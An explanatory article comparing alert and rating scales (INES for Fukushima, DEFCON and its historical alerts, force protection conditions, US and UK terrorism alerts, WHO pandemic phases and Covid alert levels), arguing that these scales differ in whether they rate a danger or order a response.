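In the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), the 20 km evacuation zone appears seven and a half hours before the level 4 rating. Dalton (2011) reported in *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4* that this first rating was based on radioactivity at the plant's boundary, which had exceeded the legal limit. If Japan had had a rule to evacuate the 20 km zone at level 5, the order would have come on 18 March, six days later than it did.

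Officials ordered the early evacuations because the loss of cooling made a large release possible. They chose the areas announced on 11 April because radiation measurements showed that people living there could receive more than 20 millisieverts in a year. They did not use INES for either decision.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident's INES rating rose from level 5 to level 7 mostly because of new information, not because the accident had become a hundred times worse, as the scale's roughly tenfold steps might suggest. *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), the 18 March notice from the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), bases level 5 on damage to the reactor cores and leaves the impact on people and the environment "to be determined". By 12 April, NISA had estimated how much radioactive material had escaped. It was also now counting the three reactors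 as one event, the IAEA reported.

METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from the ministry that oversaw NISA, gives the calculation. INES converts every radioactive substance to the amount of iodine-131 that would have the same radiation impact. A terabecquerel, the unit used, is a trillion radioactive decays per second. NISA estimated that 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137 had escaped, and each unit of caesium counts for about 40 of iodine:

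130,000 + (6,100 × about 40) = about 370,000 terabecquerels

Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands, so Fukushima's release was well above the threshold. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission made a second estimate of 630,000. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million, so the two Fukushima estimates are 7% and 12% of its total. Both accidents are rated level 7 because the scale has no higher level. If level 7 started at 50,000 and the scale continued above it in tenfold steps, NISA's estimate would keep Fukushima at level 7 and Chernobyl would be just inside level 9.

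The evacuation didn't wait for an INES rating, but it was slow and confused. Before the accident, Japan had rules about when a plant must report an emergency, but the IAEA found that no class of emergency automatically triggered measures to protect the public. Officials had planned to base their decisions on computer predictions of the public's radiation doses. The power failure at the plant cut off the data the system needed, so they had to improvise. By IAEA standards, the loss of cooling was already a General Emergency. The national evacuation order came about four and a half hours after the plant's report, and the national government didn't know that the prefecture had already issued its own. Each time the zone grew, some evacuees had to move again. More than a fifth of those from the nearest towns had to move more than six times.

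Official sources also attributed 51 deaths to the hasty evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes within 20 km. In one case, patients from Futaba Hospital, many of them bedridden, travelled about 230 km over more than ten hours. Three died on the way, and another 11 had died by early the next morning in a school with no medical facilities. From 17 March, medical teams took four days to move more than 400 patients out of the zone between 20 and 30 km. They sorted the patients by need and treated them before and during the journey, and none died.

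## DEFCON and other military readiness conditions

Japan's officials had to improvise the Fukushima evacuation partly because no class of emergency automatically triggered it. Armed forces try to avoid improvising by writing plans in advance for each of a short list of readiness conditions. A readiness condition is an order to forces to be at a given level of readiness. When a commander announces a new one, each unit carries out its plan for that condition.

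The US Army has a simple version for small units, called REDCON. At REDCON-3, half of a company works and rests, and the company must be able to move within 30 minutes of being told to. At REDCON-2, the soldiers sit alert in their vehicles with someone at every weapon, and they must be able to move within 15 minutes. At REDCON-1, they are ready to move and fight. These definitions don't describe the enemy. A commander might keep a company at REDCON-3 quite close to the enemy because the soldiers need sleep.

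### How DEFCON began

DEFCON applies the same idea to all the US armed forces. In the 1950s the large US commands each had their own readiness conditions. According to an official history by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, these differences could have caused "great confusion and misinterpretation" in an emergency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a uniform set of conditions on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November.

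The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the Joint Chiefs' memo. The Joint Chiefs wanted to direct their commands clearly and to see quickly how ready each one was. So a DEFCON number has always been used both to order a level of readiness and to report it. The memo's stated aims do not include measuring the danger from an enemy.

In 1959, NORAD relaxed the requirements of a readiness condition without changing its name. From November 1958, "Normal Readiness" required every interceptor base to keep two fighters on five-minute alert. A little over a month later, NORAD's eastern region complained that this left too few people and aircraft for training. From July 1959, bases that did not police an air defence identification zone, a strip of airspace where aircraft must identify themselves, needed the two fighters only outside working hours. NORAD's reasons were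 that it had abolished some of the zones and that crews needed training, not that Soviet bombers had become less dangerous.

A higher condition could also give forces new powers. Under a 1959 agreement, American interceptors could carry nuclear weapons over Canada once NORAD's commander declared "Air Defense Readiness", which corresponded to DEFCON 1.

Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the five DEFCONs to an agreement between the United States and Canada, after communication mix-ups in an air defence exercise called Top Hand. But the Joint Chiefs set the levels for American commands, and NORAD also answered to Canada, so it kept its own conditions for the time being and translated them into DEFCONs when it communicated with the Joint Chiefs. In January 1960 it proposed adopting the DEFCONs. Under a separate agreement from October 1959, the two governments would consult each other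 before raising the readiness of NORAD's forces in a politically sensitive crisis, and would decide together whether to announce it.

### The five levels and who sets them

The general descriptions of the levels are public. The table lists them with NORAD's 1959 readiness conditions and the code names that commanders use in exercises so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real order.

| DEFCON | Readiness | NORAD's condition in 1959 | Exercise name |
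|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Normal, at a level that forces can keep up indefinitely | Normal | Fade Out |
| 4 | Normal, with more intelligence work and tighter security | Normal, with an increased intelligence watch | Double Take |
| 3 | Above normal for some forces | Increased, conditions 1 and 2 | Round House |
| 2 | Higher still, but short of the maximum | Increased, conditions 3 and 4 | Fast Pace |
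| 1 | Maximum | Maximum | Cocked Pistol |

The Joint Chiefs' published definitions of the DEFCON levels don't contain deadlines. Tables on the internet often add them, for example that the Air Force must be able to mobilise in 15 minutes at DEFCON 3.

The Federation of American Scientists also lists two emergency conditions alongside the DEFCONs. A Defense Emergency means that a commander has confirmed a major attack on American forces overseas or on allied forces, or any open attack on the United States. An Air Defense Emergency means that an attack by aircraft or missiles on the United States, Canada or American bases in Greenland is probable, imminent or under way. Both conditions describe events, and forces go to DEFCON 1 when either is in effect.

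The President and the Secretary of Defense, or their deputies and successors, have the authority to change DEFCONs. The emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) call them the "National Command Authorities". Their orders go through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders of the large commands. Commanders can also raise the level for their own units. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen alerts in limited areas since 1959, and only four worldwide.

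One command can therefore be at a different level from the rest, so the US military may not have a single DEFCON at a given time. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4.

The detailed measures for each level are secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Current List of CJCSG/I/M/Ns* (2012), an index of their directives, marks the instruction on the alert system as Secret. The contents page of the 1979 procedures lists a section on the alert system, but the censors removed that section from the released copy. When NORAD reviewed its early histories for release in 2006, it withheld two pages from 1958 because the readiness conditions on them were "still valid today".

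Sometimes the secrecy has been hard to defend. When the historian William Burr (2009) asked the Air Force for a chronology of the October 1973 crisis, it deleted every reference to DEFCON 3, arguing that disclosure would cause "serious damage to the national security". But *The New York Times* had explained the five levels during the crisis.

### The main alerts

| Date | Level | Who decided | Reason |
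|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | 3, worldwide | Defense Secretary Thomas Gates | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris |
| October 1962 | 3 for most forces, 2 for SAC | The Kennedy administration | Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba |
| October 1973 | 3, worldwide | Henry Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and other senior officials | Fear that Soviet troops would enter the Arab-Israeli war |
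| August 1976 | 3, in Korea | The Ford White House | North Korean soldiers killed two American officers |
| September 2001 | 3, worldwide | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld | Terrorist attacks on New York and Washington |

On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 3 and sent up B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons. On 24 October it went to DEFCON 2, while most other American forces stayed at DEFCON 3. According to SAC's history of the crisis, 92.5% of its weapon systems were ready to launch within an hour, including 1,479 aircraft and 182 missiles. About 65 bombers were in the air at any moment.

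DEFCON levels set how ready forces should be and don't measure the chance of nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Strategic Air Command (SAC) was at a higher level of readiness than the Navy, although both would have fought in the same war, because SAC's bombers had to take off before Soviet missiles hit their bases. SAC also stayed at DEFCON 2 until 15 November, more than two weeks after the most dangerous days of the crisis had ended.

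Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By the 24th, Israeli troops had trapped an Egyptian army, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Washington that he might send troops unilaterally. American intelligence reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. That night Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and Secretary of State, met with a small group of officials and they ordered DEFCON 3. According to *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022), Nixon took no part because he was drunk.

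Bruce Blair, a missile officer in Montana, was in an underground launch centre when the order came. He and his partner checked that the blast doors were closed, took their launch keys and code cards out of the safes and laid them on the console. Blair later explained that they did this to save a little time and in case an officer forgot the combination to his padlock. On Guam, B-52 crews got extra bombers ready. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, found that 99.5% of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert.

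The order made little difference to the American fleet in the Mediterranean, which was already confronting the Soviet fleet. Navy pilots circled above the Soviet ships to watch for the smoke of a missile launch. One of them, Robert Rubel, told Smithsonian magazine that they hoped to report the start of a world war before they died. The pilots were in far more danger than Blair's crew in Montana, which was at the same DEFCON.

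Forces also returned to normal readiness at different times. SAC did so on 26 October, most of European Command on 31 October, and the fleet in the Mediterranean on 17 November.

DEFCON 3 was not an estimate of how likely war was. Burr and Kimball think that Brezhnev was bluffing and that Kissinger's group overreacted. If so, the chance that Soviet troops would arrive was low on the night the level went up, but the officials who gave the order couldn't be sure of that. Besides Brezhnev's message and the alert of the airborne divisions, they had seen a change in Soviet supply flights that suggested troops were on their way, and CIA reports indicating that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt.

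On 18 August 1976, a team of Americans and South Koreans went to trim a poplar tree that blocked the view between two guard posts in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. North Korean soldiers attacked them with axes and killed two American officers. General Richard Stilwell, the commander of US forces in Korea, wanted to send soldiers back to deal with the tree. The White House agreed, and American forces in Korea went from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3.

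This time the alert prepared forces for a particular operation. Trucks moved artillery and ammunition to bunkers near the border, and anti-aircraft missile crews switched to ground targets. B-52s came from Guam, other bombers from Idaho and fighters from as far away as Florida. At a briefing the night before, someone asked what would happen to one infantry company if the North Koreans opened fire, and the officer drew an X through the company's name. The soldiers went in on 21 August, and by 8 a.m. the crisis was mostly over. One infantryman told Smithsonian magazine that the two sides had come very close to exchanging bombs and missiles.

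Soldiers on that border were probably much closer to fighting at DEFCON 3 in 1976 than most American troops had been at DEFCON 3 in 1973. American forces elsewhere did not go to DEFCON 3 in 1976.

Rumsfeld ordered DEFCON 3 within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The military knew that the level was poorly suited to terrorists with hijacked airliners. Blair, by then a nuclear weapons researcher, told Smithsonian magazine that the authorities chose it as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of American bases. Because the plans for DEFCON 3 covered much more than that, bomber and missile bases also went on short-notice alert, NORAD closed the blast doors of its headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, and emergency routines restricted where the President and Vice President could go. The military returned to DEFCON 4 on 14 September.

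Officials wanted guards at the gates, but raising the DEFCON level also put nuclear bombers on alert, because one number covered both. Any protection level that bundles many safeguards can cause the same problem. Officials also raised the level even though nobody suspected that a nuclear power was behind the attack, so an observer who took DEFCON 3 as a warning of nuclear war would have been badly wrong.

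### Did the United States go to DEFCON 2 in 1991?

Many popular accounts say American forces reached DEFCON 2 twice, during the Cuban missile crisis and at the start of the Gulf War in January 1991. The evidence for 1991 is much weaker. Robert Ruby, a newspaper reporter aboard the battleship *Wisconsin*, described the captain announcing over the loudspeaker that the ship was at DEFCON 2, and an officer looking in a spy novel to find out what that meant. Other accounts say Strategic Air Command was at DEFCON 2, rather than the ship.

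In neither version were the armed forces as a whole at DEFCON 2. Smithsonian magazine lists four worldwide alerts, none more severe than DEFCON 3, and does not include 1991. Burr and Kimball describe 1973 as the last major DEFCON alert until September 2001. A captain or regional commander might well have put ships at DEFCON 2 before an American attack. In that case, the level would have been high because war was certain, not because of a nuclear threat to the United States.

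### An alert can change the danger it answers

A change of DEFCON can make war more or less likely, because an enemy government can see the alert and respond to it. By contrast, raising an asteroid's rating on the Torino scale does not affect its path.

American leaders have often used alerts as messages. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) found that from the 1948 Berlin crisis onwards the United States put forces on alert almost routinely, supposedly to deter adversaries or support its diplomacy. In 1973 Kissinger wanted a sudden, dramatic gesture to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, broadcast an uncoded message to his crews about their readiness, so Soviet listeners could understand it. The US and Canadian governments had already agreed in 1959 to discuss whether to announce an alert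 publicly.

A government that orders an alert hopes the other side will back down, but fears that it will see the alert as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert, which then looks like preparation for an attack too. Suppose the United States puts 100 extra bombers on alert, and each side responds to the other's latest increase with half as many. The Soviet Union adds 50, the United States adds 25, and the increases shrink until about 133 extra American bombers and 67 Soviet ones are on alert. If each side instead responds with one and a half times as many, the Soviet Union adds 150, the United States adds 225, and the numbers keep growing until one side stops or attacks. A government about to order an alert doesn't know which case it is in.

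The few Cold War cases are fairly reassuring about the risk of escalation. In 1962 the Soviets raised their own alert levels, but not as high as the Americans did. In Burr and Kimball's account, the American alert in 1973 disconcerted the Soviets, but they didn't react. It is less clear that these alerts worked. The Soviets did not send troops to Egypt after the Americans went to DEFCON 3, but Brezhnev may have been bluffing about sending them. The killings of 1976 had already happened when the level went up, and the alert supported an American troop operation as well as serving as a signal.

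An alert may also fail to convey its message. In October 1969 Nixon secretly ordered a series of nuclear alert measures, including flights by armed bombers over northern Alaska. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, and Burr and Kimball interpret this as an attempt to frighten Moscow into helping to end the Vietnam War. If so, it failed. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and Burr and Kimball suggest that the Soviets may have found the alert pointless or not credible. State Department historians could not find a definitive explanation for the alert in the classified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

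Alerts guard against surprise attack, but they also create a risk of accidents, because tired crews may have to fly loaded bombers. In October 1973, Ed MacNeil and his navigator were the crew of a bomber in New Hampshire. Once they had their secret war orders, the rules required each to keep the other in sight until security guards took over the aircraft, so neither could sleep. By then they had slept less than two hours in 36. If the crisis had worsened, they might have had to fly to another base, in poor weather and in the heaviest aircraft MacNeil had ever flown. He later wrote that he was becoming "uncomfortable with the odds". The political scientist Scott Sagan's *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) examined how hard it can be for political leaders to keep nuclear alerts under control.

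### Why DEFCON isn't a gauge of how near war is

Many people think DEFCON measures danger. The Aviationist, for instance, describes it as a number that ranks the threat level. Screenwriters often do the same, and some also reverse the scale, so that DEFCON 5 means war.

The government doesn't announce the current DEFCON level, so private websites publish their own estimates. In January 2023, one of them estimated that the United States was at DEFCON 3 because of Russia's war in Ukraine. It inferred a level set by secret order from public information, mostly about international tension.

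It is unclear what would make the website's DEFCON estimate correct. If it is a guess at the level the Pentagon has ordered, an estimate of DEFCON 3 is wrong whenever the Pentagon has chosen DEFCON 4, however bad the news from Ukraine. The website also needs to specify which command it means. If the estimate is a rating of the danger, the website can invent its own scale, but it has to define the levels, including how likely war must be for a 3. It can't use the Joint Chiefs' definitions, since they describe how ready forces should be. Records and instructions differ in direction of fit, because a record is meant to match the facts and an instruction is meant to be carried out. The website uses the vocabulary of an instruction to write a record.

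A real change of DEFCON would still be some evidence of danger, because leaders usually raise readiness when they are worried. But they may have other reasons, as in 2001, when officials raised the level to get guards around their bases.

An unchanged DEFCON level is also weak evidence that danger has not risen. Burr and Kimball list no major DEFCON alert between 1973 and 2001, but in those years there were false warnings of missile attacks and, in 1983, a dangerous misunderstanding over the NATO exercise Able Archer.

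### Force protection conditions and terrorism threat levels

The US military has created other readiness conditions for particular dangers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations Condition* (1999) set up a system for defending military computers and telecommunications against attack. The military has two scales for terrorism, one for the threat and one for the precautions.

Force protection conditions (FPCONs) set the precautions at military sites. There are five:

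| Condition | When commanders would normally use it |
|---|---|
| Normal | There is only the general worldwide threat of terrorism |
| Alpha | The general threat has increased, but nobody can predict its nature |
| Bravo | The threat has increased further or become more predictable |
| Charlie | An attack has happened, or intelligence suggests that one is likely |
| Delta | Terrorists have attacked the immediate area, or an attack on a particular place is imminent |

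Each condition comes with a list of measures, such as more identity checks or fewer open gates. FPCONs are readiness levels rather than a combined scale, although the right-hand column describes danger. A commander considers the threat, but also the number of available guards and relations with other countries, and may choose a stricter condition than the threat alone would suggest. If guards at a base at Bravo aren't carrying out the Bravo measures, they have to change what they are doing.

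The military's hazard rating is the terrorism threat level, which can be low, moderate, significant or high. Intelligence analysts set it for a country based on what terrorist groups there can do, what they intend, how active they are and how easily they can operate. A rating of "low" is wrong if a capable group is planning an attack there, and a commander can't lower the level by deciding to. Commanders consider the threat level, among other things, when they choose an FPCON.

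Suppose analysts rate the terrorist threat in a country as significant, and the United States has two bases there. One is a large airfield in the capital with a public road along its fence, and its commander chooses force protection condition Charlie. The other is a radar station on an island with one jetty, and its commander chooses Alpha. Both commanders accept the threat rating, but their sites need different precautions. A few months later, the airfield's commander might have to drop to Bravo because the guards are exhausted, even though the threat is still significant. Because threat and precautions have separate scales, everyone can see that the airfield has reduced its precautions while the threat remains the same. Some civilian terrorism alerts have tried to cover both threat and precautions with a single level.

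Before June 2001, the US military called its force protection conditions "threat conditions", or THREATCONs. They were levels of protection, but the name made them sound like hazard ratings, and people confused them with the State Department's terms for the threat itself. The Pentagon changed the name but kept the same scale.

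## Public alert systems that joined or separated danger and response

The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) set up the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. This scale for civilians had five "threat conditions", each with a colour. The Pentagon had stopped using that name for its own force protection conditions nine months earlier.

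| Colour | Risk of a terrorist attack | Examples of measures for federal agencies to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff and rehearse plans |
| Blue | General | Check communications and review emergency procedures |
| Yellow | Significant | Watch critical places more closely |
| Orange | High | Add precautions at public events or cancel them |
| Red | Severe | Close public buildings and restrict transport |

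The colour code combined a danger rating with a call for precautions. A higher condition meant a greater risk of attack, counting both its probability and its gravity, and the directive required federal agencies to respond to each colour with a set of protective measures. But agency heads wrote their own lists of measures, and states, cities and companies could ignore the system altogether.

### Two colours out of five

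The country started at yellow. Between September 2002 and January 2004, officials raised the whole country to orange five times, for 93 days in all, and returned it to yellow each time. They never used green, blue or red nationally.

Later alerts covered only part of the economy. Officials raised the financial districts of New York, northern New Jersey and Washington to orange in August 2004, and public transport in July 2005, after the London bombings. In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot against airliners, officials raised flights from Britain to the United States to red for three days. They raised other commercial flights to orange, and those flights were still at orange in 2009.

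*Homeland Security* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the three national orange alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. Sixteen of the 26 federal agencies that replied reported extra costs, mostly for overtime and additional guards. These averaged from about $190 a day at one agency to about $3.7 million a day at another. For the first two alerts, which lasted 40 days, state agencies reported up to about $8 million in a single state, and local authorities up to about $28 million.

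GAO warned that the figures were imprecise and should not be added up. The federal agencies' figures came to less than 1% of the year's homeland security funding, but left out indirect costs, such as the work staff didn't do while guarding doors. Some agencies and states said that more than a few days at orange exhausted their security staff, and called the effect "code-orange alert fatigue".

Many agencies didn't know how to respond to the alert colour. For the December 2003 alert, only 8 of 25 agencies said they had received information about when an attack might come, and 24 said it would have helped. One agency added precautions at all its buildings, whatever their location or risk. Another kept its orange measures in place for an extra week because nobody had told it whether Washington was still on heightened alert. At least once during the three alerts, 16 of 24 agencies learned of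 a change from the news before they heard from the Department of Homeland Security.

### When the precautions affect the rating

On 27 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, officials lowered the threat level from orange to yellow. Publicly, they cited a review of the intelligence and the end of the Hajj pilgrimage. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) repeats a different explanation that an anonymous official gave the press. According to the official, the administration expected to raise the level when the war began, and from orange the next step would be red, which meant closing public buildings and might cause panic.

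If the official was right, the administration called the danger "significant" instead of "high" because of the precautions attached to a colour two steps up. One anonymous source is weak evidence, though. The administration returned to orange on 17 March, just before the invasion, but it would probably have done so whether or not the official was right.

In November 2004 officials lowered the financial districts to yellow, partly because buildings there now had permanent protective measures. This was reasonable, since the colour was supposed to reflect the risk and the risk had probably fallen. But when one scale both rates the remaining risk and sets the precautions, better precautions lower the colour, which then calls for fewer precautions. If the banks had responded to yellow by sending the new guards home, the risk would have gone up again. A scale that rated only the terrorists' intentions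 and abilities would not have had this problem.

### Was the combination to blame?

Shapiro and Cohen blame distrust more than the combination of danger and response. The federal government couldn't order states and companies to take precautions, so an alert had to persuade them that precautions were worth the cost. Whether an alert can do that depends on how often people think the government raises false alarms.

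Suppose a company's managers believe that an attack happens in 1 month out of 100, and that the government issues an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of quiet months. Out of 10,000 months, 80 would have an alert followed by an attack and 495 would have a false alarm, so the managers would take an alert to mean about a 14% chance of an attack (80 out of 575). If they came to believe that the government issues alerts in 20% of quiet months, their estimate would drop to about 4%.

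The managers also want to know whether an attack would hit their own building. Say that an attack would cost them $50 million and that $500,000 of precautions would prevent the loss:

| Alert | Chance that this building is hit | Expected loss without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, covers 1,000 buildings | 0.014% | About $7,000 |
| Distrusted, covers 10 buildings | 0.39% | About $190,000 |
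| Trusted, covers 10 buildings | 1.4% | About $700,000 |

Only the last alert is worth acting on. The public also tends to lose trust even when the system works, because people usually can't tell a prevented attack from a false alarm.

Shapiro and Cohen found that none of the orange alerts in the US colour-coded terrorism warning system up to mid-2007 had ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell. Police in Phoenix put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. Polls in 2003 found that 73% of Americans could name the current colour, but only 9% had changed their routine because of the alerts. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political purposes. President Bush's approval rating rose by about three points on average after the level went up, but that doesn't show that anyone raised the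 level to improve his rating.

Shapiro and Cohen also object that the colours weren't tied to any definite action. In two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what agencies should do at red. One state planned to guard its bankruptcy courts because it reasoned that a red alert would damage the economy and lead to foreclosures, and that angry farmers might then attack the courts. Another wanted to protect a remote rail junction because 90% of the state's cattle passed through it.

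*Color Bind* proposes tying danger and response more closely together. The government would agree in advance with states and industry on specific measures and the kind of intelligence that would justify each one. A company asked to double its guards would then know roughly how serious the evidence was without seeing it. The paper is good evidence against a vague combined scale, but it doesn't support splitting the scale in two.

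The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) reports that a task force reviewing the system found the colours had worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services but poorly for the public. Members felt that the level went up without any proper system for bringing it down. They split evenly on whether to keep a graded scale but agreed that any scale that was kept would need substantial reform.

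The government dropped the colours in April 2011. The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) describes the replacement, in which each alert rates the threat as "elevated" or "imminent", summarises it, lists steps that people can take, and has an end date. The precautions now depend on the alert's text rather than its grade, so two "elevated" alerts can recommend different things. It is hard to tell whether this works better, because *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis by Grossman (2015), found that the new system had issued no alerts since it began. The Department of Homeland Security later added bulletins, which describe general trends.

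### Britain's separate scales for threat and response

British military sites and many government buildings used to display a single alert state, code-named BIKINI, which ran from white to red. The security services also had threat levels for terrorism, but kept them secret. In the summer of 2006 the government began to publish a national threat level and adopted a separate scale for the response. ProtectUK, a website where the police and government give security advice, matches the two in ProtectUK's *Threat and Response Levels*:

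| Threat level | Likelihood of an attack | Usual response level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Highly unlikely | Normal |
| Moderate | Possible but not likely | Normal |
| Substantial | Likely | Heightened |
| Severe | Highly likely | Heightened |
| Critical | Highly likely in the near future | Exceptional |

The threat level is a hazard rating that covers only how likely an attack is, whereas the American colours also covered how bad it would be. The response level is a protection level, in which "normal" means routine security and "exceptional" means maximum security.

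The threat level and the response level do not always change together. There are five threat levels and only three response levels, so a rise from substantial to severe normally leaves the response at heightened. The UK Government's *NSM Stakeholder Menu of Tactical Options*, guidance that it has since withdrawn, explains that a response level comes from a detailed assessment of risk, so it may stay the same when the threat level changes. The assessment also covers how vulnerable a business or place is and how much risk is acceptable. For example, a concert hall that has to take down its security barriers for repairs may need more guards even though an attack is no more likely.

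Having two scales also lets the government publish one and withhold the other. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels* advises organisations not to reveal the measures within each response level, because terrorists could use the information to plan.

In practice the scales stay close together. A notice on ProtectUK after a rise to severe stated that the building response level at severe "is set at 'Heightened'", which reads more like a fixed rule than a fresh assessment. The government deployed soldiers when the threat level rose to critical after the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. So the British system links response to danger by default, but each site can depart from that default.

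A threat level kept separate from the response can still be wrong. *Britain Begins Publicizing Terror Threat Level*, a news report on the Infowarrior mailing list, says the security services had lowered their threat level two months before the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which killed 52 people. The Cabinet Office's *Threat Levels* warns that the information behind a level may be incomplete, and says officials take this into account when they decide on security.

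### WHO's pandemic phases in 2009

WHO's 2009 scale for influenza pandemics had six phases, and the upper ones depended on where the virus was spreading, not on how severe the illness was. Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required them in at least one country in another region.

A new H1N1 influenza virus, usually called swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. WHO raised its pandemic alert to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 on 29 April. It declared phase 6 on 11 June, when it had reports of nearly 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths in 74 countries. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said that day that most patients had mild symptoms and that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity.

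WHO was correct to declare phase 6, because its phases described the spread of a virus and this one was spreading in several regions. But governments had made plans and contracts that treated phase 6 as a sign of a severe disease. Many had written their pandemic plans with H5N1 bird flu in mind, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Several, including Britain's, had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6.

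Suppose two viruses each infect 18 million people in a country of 60 million. One kills 1 in 5,000 of those infected, causing 3,600 deaths, and the other kills 1 in 50, causing 360,000. Both would be phase 6, so a plan that started automatically at phase 6 would lead to the same response to both.

At the World Health Assembly in May 2009, Britain and Japan were among the countries that asked WHO to consider severity before it declared a pandemic. Adding severity to the scale might have been sensible, but doing so in the middle of an outbreak would have meant redefining phase 6 partly to avoid the responses it would trigger.

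After the 2009 H1N1 pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit vaccine makers. WHO had added to the suspicion in May 2009 by removing a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. A committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported on WHO's handling of the pandemic in 2011. It found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of severity and called the phase structure needlessly complex. It recommended fewer phases and a separate assessment of severity.

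WHO's 2013 interim guidance has four global phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. They describe the worldwide situation, and each country should choose its own measures based on its national risk. A country can therefore respond to a bad outbreak before WHO declares a pandemic, and it doesn't have to act on the declaration alone if it has few cases. The scale is still a hazard rating, and the guidance mainly changed how governments should use it.

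The old phases didn't cause all the problems. Vaccine makers needed months to produce a vaccine, and a better scale wouldn't have sped up the growth of the virus in their factories. In many countries, the vaccine arrived after most of the infections. Severity was also hard to measure in the first weeks, when most mild cases went uncounted. The death toll stayed uncertain for years. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year.

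### Covid-19 alert levels in Britain and New Zealand

On 10 May 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a five-level Covid alert scale for the United Kingdom. Level 3 meant that the epidemic was in general circulation. Level 4 meant that transmission was also high or rising exponentially, and level 5 that the health service was also at risk of being overwhelmed. The scale was a hazard rating because its levels described the epidemic, but Johnson also said that the level would "tell us how tough we have to be". The government's plan, published the next day, matched the existing restrictions to level 4 and a gradual relaxation to level 3.

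The government started to relax the rules in England while the UK was still at level 4. On 1 June some pupils went back to school and groups of up to six could meet outdoors. On 15 June shops selling non-essential goods reopened. The chief medical officers of the four nations did not lower the level to 3 until 19 June.

Ministers could partly defend the changes, since Johnson had spoken of moving towards level 3 "in steps". Infections continued to fall during June, so there is little sign that these particular changes did harm. But they made the alert level less useful, because anybody who had learned in May that level 4 meant lockdown would have been wrong by the middle of June. And because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own rules, people could never have learned what they were allowed to do from one level for the whole United Kingdom.

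In October 2020 England adopted another scale, confusingly named "local Covid alert levels". Its three levels, medium, high and very high, determined which rules applied in each area. The national level continued to describe the epidemic. It was 3 in July 2020, when England still had many restrictions, and 3 again in July 2021, when the government removed most of them. By then most adults had been vaccinated, so the same amount of infection did much less harm, but the level didn't reflect this.

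New Zealand announced a four-level alert system on 21 March 2020, with rules for each level. At level 4, people had to stay at home except for essential work, food shopping, medical care and local exercise. At level 1, life was nearly normal apart from the closed border. The official table also described the state of the epidemic at each level, so on paper the scale combined danger and response.

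In practice, the rules attached to each alert level took priority over its description of the risk. New Zealand's Cabinet chose the level after taking health advice, and it also considered the economy and whether people would comply. In August 2021 it put the whole country at level 4 after health officials found a single case in the community, although the alert table associated that level with widespread outbreaks. Ministers feared the fast-spreading Delta variant and wanted to act before there were outbreaks. Level 4 did not accurately describe the situation, but it was a clear instruction to stay at home.

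| | United Kingdom, May 2020 | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the level | Chief medical officers | The Cabinet |
| What the level mainly did | Described the epidemic | Set the rules |
| Where people found the rules | In separate law and guidance from four governments | In the list for each level |
| How the number and the rules came apart | England relaxed its rules at level 4 | Ministers changed the list for a level |

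New Zealand's levels didn't keep fixed meanings either. In May 2020 the government raised the limit on gatherings at level 2 from 10 people to 100. In August it moved Auckland to what people called "level 2.5", which was level 2 with tighter limits on gatherings. In October 2021 it divided Auckland's level 3 into steps. Each time, ministers wanted a combination of rules that no existing level provided. People could at least tell from the half-level that the rules had changed, which they couldn't tell from Britain's level 4 in June 2020.

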